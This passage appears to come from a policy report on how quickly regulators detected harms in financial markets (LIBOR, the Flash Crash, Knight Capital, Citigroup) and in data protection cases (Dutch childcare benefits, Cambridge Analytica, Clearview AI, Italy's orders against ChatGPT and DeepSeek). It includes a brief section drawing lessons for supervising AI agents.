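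American investigators began looking into LIBOR in 2008, two years before the FSA opened its formal investigation. The FSA's internal auditors later found that it had received repeated signs of low submissions during the crisis and had been slow to follow them up. Part of the explanation is that LIBOR submissions were outside the regulatory perimeter. A trade association ran LIBOR, and submitting an estimate became a regulated activity only in April 2013. Yet when the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012, it could rely on the Principles, including the duty to observe proper standards of market conduct. As with PPI, the FSA was able to apply a broad rule to conduct that no specific rule covered, but it did so several years late.

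Most of the proof came from emails and chat messages. In one, a grateful trader at another firm promised a contact at Barclays a bottle of Bollinger. The banks had stored many of these messages, and a search for a few obvious phrases would have found some of them, but nobody searched until investigators asked. The messages showed what traders had wanted, but not always that the resulting submissions were dishonest. In July 2025 the Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two former traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, because the trial judges had not properly left that question to the juries.

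### Principles, supervisors or a theory of markets?

After the crash, many people blamed principles-based regulation. The FSA dropped the label and began to call itself outcomes-focused. Sants said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

Black shows why this is too simple by distinguishing how a rulebook is written from how a regulator applies it. A regulator can apply detailed rules flexibly or apply a principle mechanically. The FSA's rulebook had eleven Principles and several thousand pages of rules beneath them. After the crisis, the FSA kept the Principles but changed how it supervised firms. Between October 2008 and January 2010, for example, it interviewed 332 candidates for senior posts at financial firms and rejected 25. Before the crisis, approving candidates had largely been an administrative check on their honesty.

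According to the FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009), supervisors had assumed that markets mostly corrected themselves and that a firm's managers understood its risks better than any regulator could. They therefore checked whether the firm had proper systems and reporting lines, and seldom challenged its business model, even though their supervision was called outcome-focused. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, also told MPs that all the political pressure on the FSA had been for lighter-touch regulation.

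Black concludes that the FSA may not have been "principles based enough". Its intrusive retail programme, Treating Customers Fairly, was already making firms collect evidence about outcomes and send mystery shoppers to test their own sales teams. The FSA did nothing similar when supervising banks' finances. Black attributes the difference partly to politics, since retail customers vote and London was competing with New York for wholesale business.

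PPI weakens this argument, because the mis-selling continued in the very markets that the retail programme covered. Intensive supervision of outcomes was evidently not enough without a readiness to act against a whole industry. Insurance, which the FSA supervised under the same Principles, gives Black better support. Turner credits the FSA with major reforms between 2002 and 2004 to the financial supervision of insurers, which left them better able to withstand the crisis.

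Turner blames the wider banking crisis mostly on theory. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund wrote that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the banking system more resilient. Most regulators agreed, and they saw figures that might have alarmed them as signs of progress. Banks' own risk models were also reassuring. A common method, value-at-risk, used recent price movements to estimate how much a bank might lose, so a calm year produced a low estimate. It also assumed that other firms would not react in the same way at the same time. By this measure, risk was low in spring 2007.

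Examining each bank's model separately could not have exposed that error, because the danger came from what the banks would do together. Turner judged the lack of a system-wide view far more important to the crisis than any failure in supervising particular firms. The Bank of England analysed the whole system but did not turn its warnings into action, while the FSA, which had the power to act on banks, looked at them one by one. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank, called this gap between the two institutions "underlap".

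A regulator has an interest in blaming a mistake that everyone else made too. MPs on the Treasury Committee wrote in *Banking Crisis* that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks. The FSA's internal auditors had also found that Northern Rock's supervision was at the extreme end of the cases they reviewed, which a shared theory cannot explain. The theory accounts well for the crisis as a whole, while neglect accounts for the failure to challenge Northern Rock. There is little evidence that broadly worded rules caused either the crisis or that failure.

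### Countries with more detailed rules

The international comparison supports that conclusion. The American system prevented bank failures no better than the British one, although American regulators inspected banks closely, down to individual loan files. According to Turner, more than 30 staff from one federal agency worked on site at a bank of Citibank's size, and other agencies sent staff too. A major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors even after the FSA's reforms, none of them permanently on site.

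Canada supervised in a style closer to Britain's and fared relatively well. Turner suggests that this had more to do with a cap on banks' borrowing relative to their capital and with compulsory insurance for mortgages with small deposits than with its style of supervision. Spain supervised more intensively and also seemed to be doing well in early 2009, and Turner pointed to the reserves that Spanish banks had to build up in good years. But in 2012 Spain needed about €41 billion in European loans to rescue its banks.

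The form of a rule may still matter. Building societies faced a precise legal limit on wholesale funding, which Northern Rock escaped by becoming a bank. Had the limit still applied, Northern Rock could not have built its funding model, and nobody would have needed to foresee the freeze of 2007. But banks also faced a precise rule, which required them to hold enough liquid assets to survive the first week of a crisis, and Northern Rock needed rescue after five weeks. A numerical limit can work without a watchful supervisor only if it limits the right quantity.

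### What carries over to AI

Bank runs, mis-selling and rigged prices were all familiar kinds of failure long before 2005, but the FSA was still slow to act on them. A regulator would probably be no faster to act on a qualitatively new kind.

The problem of shared assumptions applies most directly to AI. Regulators in 2006 had data about Northern Rock and a theory that made the data look harmless. Firms that deploy AI agents could make a similar mistake if each tests its own agent and assumes that everyone else's will behave independently. Supervisors can also apply the LIBOR reporters' method by comparing what an AI system reports with a measure that the system does not produce or control.

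Evidence that came from people in these cases is less likely to exist when AI does the work. LIBOR traders had to ask one another for favours, which left a record that investigators could read. PPI sales staff knew what they were telling customers, and some could later describe it. A bank that has replaced such people with an AI agent may have neither kind of evidence.

Regulators may also have less time with AI. PPI mis-selling lasted for more than a decade, and even with Northern Rock the authorities had five weeks between the market freeze and the run. But if a firm has kept the version of the AI agent it was using, investigators can repeat a conversation a thousand times with one fact about the customer changed, which the FSA could not do with a human salesman.

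## How did regulators learn of the risks of algorithmic trading?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. Some programs only carry out a person's decision, for example by splitting a large sale into small pieces so that it moves the price less. Others trade to make a profit for the firms that run them. The fastest of these belong to high-frequency traders and may buy and sell thousands of times a day. By early 2010, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of the trading in American shares. Programs that learn to charge collusive prices are a separate problem. Most trading programs follow fixed instructions and are far simpler than AI agents, but they can do serious damage before a supervisor hears about it.

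| | Flash Crash | Sarao's spoofing | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 May 2010, 2:32 p.m. | By September 2008 | 1 August 2012, 9:30 a.m. | 2 May 2022, 8:56 a.m. |
| First to notice | Traders, within minutes | The exchange, by March 2009 | Knight's staff, at the opening | The trader, within 14 minutes |
| Authority's recognition | Same day; official explanation after 147 days | After an outsider's tip; charges in April 2015 | August 2012 | Weak controls from 2018; the error in May 2022 |
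| Effective restraint | 2:45 p.m., automatic pause | April 2015, arrest | After about 45 minutes, by Knight | 9:10 a.m., by the trader |
| Cost | Almost $1 trillion of share value, briefly | At least $12.9 million in illicit profit | Over $460 million | $48 million |

### The Flash Crash

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This official account comes from staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko,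 Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length.

Under a rule of this kind, selling can trigger more selling. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. High-frequency traders buy some of them and quickly resell them, often to one another, and each resale adds to the volume. If volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new investor wants to buy. In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, standing buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

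At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover, though individual shares took longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal soon after 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

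The United States already had market-wide trading halts, introduced after the crash of 1987. They required a drop of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, and this fall was about 9%.

The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted less than an hour and was obvious without a surveillance system, but its cause was harder to identify. Within four days, CME announced that it had found no sign that algorithmic trading in its index futures was responsible, and it pointed to the stock exchanges instead. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the joint staff's preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

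The official account drew partly on the first draft of work by Kirilenko and colleagues, though their work is sometimes cited against it. Using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade, they found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed, whereas slower market makers did. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. This evidence fits the official view that a huge sale overwhelmed the market, but it counts against the popular idea that high-frequency traders suddenly changed their behavior.

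Others dispute more of the story. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never sold at the prices buyers were offering but waited for buyers to accept its own, which would make it a less likely cause of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) found instead that about half of the fund's orders did sell at once. It stresses a breakdown of arbitrage, the buying in one market and selling in another that normally keeps prices aligned. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. System-wide monitoring might therefore have given a very short warning, but researchers recognised the signal only years later.

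### The trader missing from the report

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from London and specialised in spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. A program he had commissioned placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, which let Sarao buy cheaply.

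The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found in its *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction* (2016) that these orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible E-mini sell orders on the day of the crash. The program changed them more than 19,000 times before Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., five minutes before the low.

The official report did not mention him. Andrei Kirilenko, formerly the CFTC's chief economist, told Bloomberg that the staff had studied mainly completed trades in these futures. Their data showed who had sold and at what price but could not identify spoofers, who place orders they intend to cancel before the trades are completed.

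The exchange, CME, did have a record of every order, and it had noticed Sarao more than a year before the crash. According to the Justice Department's complaint, quoted in Business Insider's *The trader allegedly connected to the 2010 'Flash Crash' supposedly bragged about*, CME contacted him in March 2009 about orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, it reminded him that orders must be genuine. Sarao told his broker that he had answered with an insult, and he continued to trade.

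The case against Sarao began with an anonymous whistleblower who had no inside knowledge of his business. The whistleblower spent hundreds of hours analysing market data and took the results to the CFTC, according to the whistleblower's lawyers, Hagens Berman. British police arrested Sarao in April 2015, six years after the exchange first contacted him.

It is uncertain how much Sarao contributed to the crash. He admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The official report had named this imbalance as a cause without knowing who was behind part of it. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, support the official explanation and consider it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, as FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports. The court's figures support their view.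 Sarao switched on his main program 3,653 times over several years and the market crashed like this only once, although he used the program unusually heavily that day.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). He then taught investigators how to recognise spoofing, and they used what he told them to reprogram their detection software, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. In January 2020, a judge cited this cooperation in sentencing him to a year of home detention instead of prison (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

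### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how a faulty software installation nearly destroyed the firm in one morning. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. The new software reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had not deleted.

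Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to determine when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. On 1 August 2012 customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market long after the customers' orders had been filled.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Its engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

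That is an average of

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute,

or about $170,000 a second. The average is rough, since Knight realised part of the loss afterwards, but it is good enough for the test of timely detection. Suppose that a loss of $50 million counts as serious. Then H, the time to serious harm, is about five minutes. A regulator that learned of the fault the instant it began, and needed ten minutes to find the right person at Knight and have the system disconnected, would still have been too late. Only a control that worked automatically could have met the deadline.

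The account where Knight's unexplained trades accumulated already had a position limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to the order system. Knight relied instead on somebody watching a screen that did not display the limits. Knight's unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped trading almost at once.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before the market opened.

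Regulators had already considered this kind of failure. In January 2010, before the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed the market access rule for brokers with direct electronic access to exchanges. It adopted the rule that November, and the rule applied to Knight from July 2011. Brokers had to block erroneous orders and orders that would take them beyond preset capital limits, and their chief executives had to certify compliance every year.

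Knight's compliance department listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied with the rule. It did not ask what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight had fixed only that system. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, its first penalty under the rule, which SEC (2013) called "essential for protecting the markets". The SEC had foreseen the danger quite well and written a detailed rule, but until the disaster Knight itself judged whether it complied.

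### Citigroup in 2022

By 2022 the rules were much more extensive. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, had applied since January 2018, and Britain kept its requirements for algorithmic trading after leaving the EU. An error at Citigroup's London broker on 2 May 2022 tested these reforms.

A trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the box for the number of units. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the system built a basket of shares worth $444 billion and displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that a trader could override.

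Automatic controls then stopped $255 billion before any trading began and suspended orders for another $163 billion, which together made up 94% of the basket. The remainder went to a program that was supposed to sell it gradually over the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion by 9:10 a.m., when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders. Meanwhile, an index of continental European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes.

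The trader cancelled the orders without help from the monitoring teams. One team was on leave, and its replacement did not pass on 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts the team should have seen. The team emailed a warning 21 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, then waited four hours before following up.

Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss, on an error that could have been far larger. This is some evidence that automatic blocks work, but the comparison overstates the reforms' effect, because Citigroup's program was designed to sell slowly, while Knight's had lost the instruction to stop. Citigroup's London desk also lacked the most important block, a cap on the total value of a basket, which the New York desk had had since 2013.

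The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of big banks, recognised the weakness in Citigroup's trading controls years before the accident. Its *Final Notice* (2024) says that it had repeatedly criticised those controls from 2018. In May 2018, staff overlooked a rejected order partly because their software did not rank alerts by size, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Citigroup reported its progress to the authority and fixed most of the problems it had identified, but this did not prevent the accident.

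In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules (11KBW, 2024). Both regulators also relied on broad duties, such as acting with skill and care, so they could probably have punished the firm without the specific rules, though these told Citigroup more precisely what to build.

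### Halts, limits and labels

The first reform after the Flash Crash came before anyone had explained the crash. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told senators on 20 May that the commission was working with exchanges on pauses in trading of individual shares. Under the pilot that began in June, trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A pause is useful whether the cause is a fund selling clumsily, a spoofer or a typing error, so regulators did not need to wait for the investigation.

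| Measure | What it does | Singles out algorithms? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| American price limits and pauses for single shares | Stop trades too far from recent prices | No | Permanent since 2019 |
| American market-wide halts | Stop all share trading after a fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | No | Revised in 2013; used four times in March 2020 |
| Market access rule | Requires limits on orders before they reach the market | No, covers all orders sent through electronic access | In force since 2011 |
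| MiFID II kill function | Lets a firm cancel all its outstanding orders at once | Yes | In force since 2018 |
| MiFID II labels | Identify the algorithm behind an order | Yes | In force since 2018 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Records orders and trades across American share and options markets | No | Collecting brokers' data since 2020 |

Trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price limits on individual securities triggered almost 1,300 halts. Many were in exchange-traded funds, whose prices fell far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not tell what halted shares were worth. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a halt.

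When something goes wrong, labels on orders let an investigator trace an order to a particular program instead of only to a firm, though they do not prevent the failure. Knight's engineers might have found the fault sooner if the stray orders had been labelled Power Peg. MiFID II also makes firms test their algorithms and tell their regulator that they use them. A supervisor cannot collect such information under a technology-neutral rule, because the rule has to specify whose identity firms must record.

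The American audit trail was meant to bring together the scattered data that had slowed the investigation of the Flash Crash. The SEC proposed it within three weeks of the crash and adopted the rule in 2012, but brokers began reporting only in 2020. Arguments over its cost and privacy have continued ever since, and in February 2025 the SEC let firms stop supplying customers' names, addresses and years of birth. The trail also does not cover futures, so if it had existed in 2010, it would have recorded the chaotic trading in shares but none of Sarao's orders for E-mini futures.

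### From Regulation AT to three principles

The CFTC first tried to regulate trading programs in detail. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required many algorithmic traders to register and adopt specified controls and tests. This first draft would also have let the CFTC inspect source code without a subpoena. Trading firms strongly opposed this because they regard their code as their most valuable secret. The CFTC softened the proposal a year later and withdrew it in June 2020.

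In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted three Electronic Trading Risk Principles, by three votes to two. These require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders before execution, and to notify the CFTC promptly of significant disruptions. The principles do not define algorithmic trading, which avoids arguments over what counts as algorithmic trading. They also suit the exchanges, which had already built many such controls.

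Choosing the principles over Regulation AT probably did little to weaken protection against damage. A filter needs only an order's size and price, and Citigroup's accident shows why it should check human input as well. But Regulation AT would have let the CFTC learn more for itself, through a register of algorithmic traders and a way to examine their programs. The principles leave that knowledge mostly with the exchanges, as in the years when CME was writing to Sarao. Exchanges must report disruptions, but spoofing can continue for years without causing one.

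### Did the law need to mention spoofing?

General laws could be used against spoofing by algorithm, though more easily in some places than in others. In 2013 the FCA fined Michael Coscia, an American trader, about $900,000 for using a program to place misleading orders in London energy futures. The FCA relied on a general ban on orders that give a false or misleading impression, which did not require it to prove intent.

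In the United States, a specific ban on spoofing took effect on 16 July 2011, too late to apply to the Flash Crash. The court nevertheless found that Sarao had broken the older law against manipulation on the day of the crash. To do so, it had to find that he could influence prices, that he intended to, that prices became artificial, and that he was the cause. The spoofing ban requires only that a trader placed an order intending to cancel it before execution. Because the ban is defined by conduct rather than technology, it applies equally to spoofing by program and by hand, both of which Sarao did.

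Under either kind of law, firms and the FCA still need surveillance to find spoofers. In 2022 the FCA fined the same Citigroup broker £12.6 million over failures in the broker's monitoring for market abuse (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2022).

Trading halts work because everyone can see prices and the authorities can decide in advance how large a price move should trigger a halt. No comparable number identifies a spoofer, since honest market makers also cancel most of their orders. Investigators had to know what pattern to look for, and they learned it first from an outsider whose suspicions were based on data and later from Sarao.

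## Did data protection law catch new AI harms in time?

Data protection authorities supervise almost every organisation that keeps records about people, from banks to dentists, but they have no equivalent of the market data that financial regulators collect each day. They learn of problems mostly from complaints, the press and organisations that report their own data breaches. In five cases involving profiling, facial recognition or chatbots, authorities opened an investigation between ten days and about six years after the problem began.

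### Broad principles and one rule about machines

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 5 requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, to collect no more than they need for a stated purpose, and to keep the data accurate and secure. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including storing and deleting it, and is lawful only on one of six grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. These rules apply whatever technology is used and, under recital 15, cover even paper records in a structured filing system.

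The organisation must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which holds the evidence, but only once somebody has asked for proof.

Article 22 is the main exception to this neutrality, because it singles out automation. It descends from a 1978 French law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This would normally cover an automatic mortgage refusal but not a film recommendation. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

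The word "solely" leaves a gap, since an organisation might avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The UK has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, though the original remains in force in the EU, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make significant automated decisions on a wider range of grounds. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them object, reach a human and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also treats a decision as solely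 automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a token approval no longer avoids the safeguards. As a result, more of the people affected should find out that a decision was automated.

### Five cases

| Case | Start | First outside warning | Authority's recognition | Effective restraint | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | 2014, parents' lawyer | 2019, Dutch authority | October 2018 for the use of nationality in the model; later for the harsh recoveries | Lawyer, ombudsman, journalists |
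| Cambridge Analytica | 2014 | December 2015, *The Guardian* | May 2017, British authority | May 2018, company closed | Journalists, former employee |
| Clearview AI | 2017 | January 2020, *The New York Times* | July 2020, British authority | None for Europeans already in the database | Researcher, journalist |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | March 2023, users and press | March 2023, Italian authority | Within days of the order | Users |
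| DeepSeek | January 2025 | 28 January 2025, consumer groups | Same day, Italian authority | Partial: app withdrawn, website still open | Consumer groups |

Measuring the ChatGPT and DeepSeek cases from each product's launch makes the regulator look faster than it was, because some of the practices at issue began earlier.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The model was trained on earlier applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect, and it scored each new application. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International later reported that they did not know why those applications had scored high.

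A parent picked by the model who had missed a form or a small payment might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The model influenced who risked these repayments, but they were so harsh because of how officials and judges read the benefits law. The tax authority also pursued many families without using the model. Because an employee took the final decision, Article 22 would probably not have applied.

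In 2014 the lawyer Eva González Pérez began challenging the tax authority's treatment of a group of parents. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had treated 232 families unfairly and recommended compensation. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then investigated for years. All of them worked from letters, unpaid benefits and case files, which showed that families were suffering but not how the tax authority had selected them. People have a legal right to see their own data, but some parents who asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text.

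The Dutch data protection authority opened a formal investigation in 2019, after the tax authority had removed nationality from the model in October 2018. In July 2020 the regulator concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. According to Reed and colleagues, the defence that no human had chosen to discriminate failed. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

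Six years is a long time to detect a fault this simple. Nationality was an explicit input, so an inspector could have found it in minutes by asking for the list of inputs. If the model had instead inferred nationality from names or addresses, the list would not have revealed it, and the inspector would have had to compare how often the model picked people from different groups.

### Cambridge Analytica

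In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, paid people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends. About 270,000 people installed the app, and it gathered data on as many as 87 million people, or roughly 320 per install. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used it to predict voters' personalities and target advertising.

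Regulators had known about the loophole since 2011, when Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority that apps could obtain data about people who had never agreed to it. The authority audited Facebook that year and the next, but Facebook did not fully cut off such access until 2015. In December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica was using data of this kind for an American presidential candidate. Facebook asked the companies to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had.

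Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began a broad investigation of political data analysis in May 2017, after more newspaper articles. The case became urgent only in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, described the operation in the press. The ICO then needed several days to get a warrant to search the company's offices. Parliament, which was already debating a new data protection law, strengthened the ICO's inspection powers that spring.

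In October 2018 the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law and less than the company took in every ten minutes. Facebook later paid without admitting liability. When the ICO finished its work in 2020, it found that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used common methods and had itself doubted how well they worked. Data was certainly misused, but no effect on any election has been proven. Without a measurable harm, H in the test for timely detection has no date, although people lost control of their data as soon as the app took it.

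### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, collects photographs of faces from websites and social media. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software finds other pictures of that person, with links to the source pages. For more than two years the company attracted almost no public attention. Then a researcher who had requested records from American police forces found a document about it and alerted Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times*. Hill's article appeared in January 2020, when the database held about three billion images.

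People had no way to notice that Clearview had added them to its database. The company copied pictures that were already public and left the originals unchanged, and people whom the police identified using the database would usually not learn how. No European authority had detected the company before the article, though it had collected the data of millions of Europeans.

Enforcement was slow even after the facts had been published. The ICO and its Australian counterpart opened a joint investigation of Clearview in July 2020, and privacy groups challenged the company in several countries in May 2021 (Euronews, *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview*, 2021). The Italian authority decided its case in February 2022, the British one in May, the Greek one in July and the French one in October. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million. France added €5.2 million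 in 2023 because the company had ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total in the EU alone to nearly €96 million. Clearview is not known to have paid any of these fines.

The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal found that Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial reach but outside its subject matter, because the company served foreign law enforcement. The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025. It held that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents and that working for foreign governments did not exempt the company, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

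That ruling settled only whether the ICO could act. The tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand (RPC, *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, 2026). Clearview then appealed on jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case over three days in October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). By then, nearly seven years after the newspaper article, no British court had considered whether Clearview broke the law.

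A victory might not produce any money, because Clearview has no European office or assets to seize and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and says it is going badly.

An American lawsuit achieved more. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued Clearview under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Two years later the company settled and agreed not to sell access to its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. The lawsuit probably worked mainly because Clearview could not ignore the court's orders. But the Illinois law also names particular kinds of data and lets individuals sue, so the result could be read as a point in favour of specific rules.

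### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later said that names, email addresses and the last four digits of some subscribers' card numbers might also have been visible. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened its investigation after reading about the bug in the press, according to its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Organisations normally have 72 hours to report a serious breach to the authority, and the Garante later found that OpenAI had failed to report this one to it.

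Ten days after the bug and four months after the launch, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its president issued the order alone, under an urgent procedure, and the other members ratified it nine days later. OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

The order covered much more than the bug, which OpenAI had already fixed. The Garante objected that the company had not told people it was using their data to train its models, had no legal basis for doing so, produced false statements about real people and did not check users' ages. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI had carried out seven measures, with two more to follow.

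ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April, after OpenAI had published an explanation of how it trained its models, added a form that let people object to the use of their data, and begun asking users for their date of birth. Some of these changes reached users across Europe. But a child could get past the age check by entering a false birth year. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and offered an email address and a form in the meantime. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children.

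The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (PPC Land, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers mostly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no such office when the investigation began, but the Irish authority recognised its Irish subsidiary as its main EU office in February 2024. The Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish authority. The annulled decision had been the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

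The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Euroconsumers' *The full story of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the chatbot was released on 20 January 2025 and had been downloaded 2.6 million times a week later. On 28 January Euroconsumers and its Italian member, Altroconsumo, published an analysis of DeepSeek's data policies and asked the Garante for a temporary restriction. They objected, among other things, that the service sent Europeans' data to China without the required safeguards. The Garante wrote to the two companies behind DeepSeek that day. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

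The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Longo found in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italian law let authorities make internet providers block pirated football and illegal betting, but not services that broke privacy law. Without such a power, the Garante told Longo's newspaper, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

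### Why were these two orders so fast?

The wording of the law explains little about whether harms were caught in time. All five cases depended on broad principles, and the older law that applied to Cambridge Analytica had much the same ones. Having a single, easily identified organisation responsible is not enough either. The Dutch tax authority was a known public body, and it had been public knowledge since January 2020 who ran Clearview.

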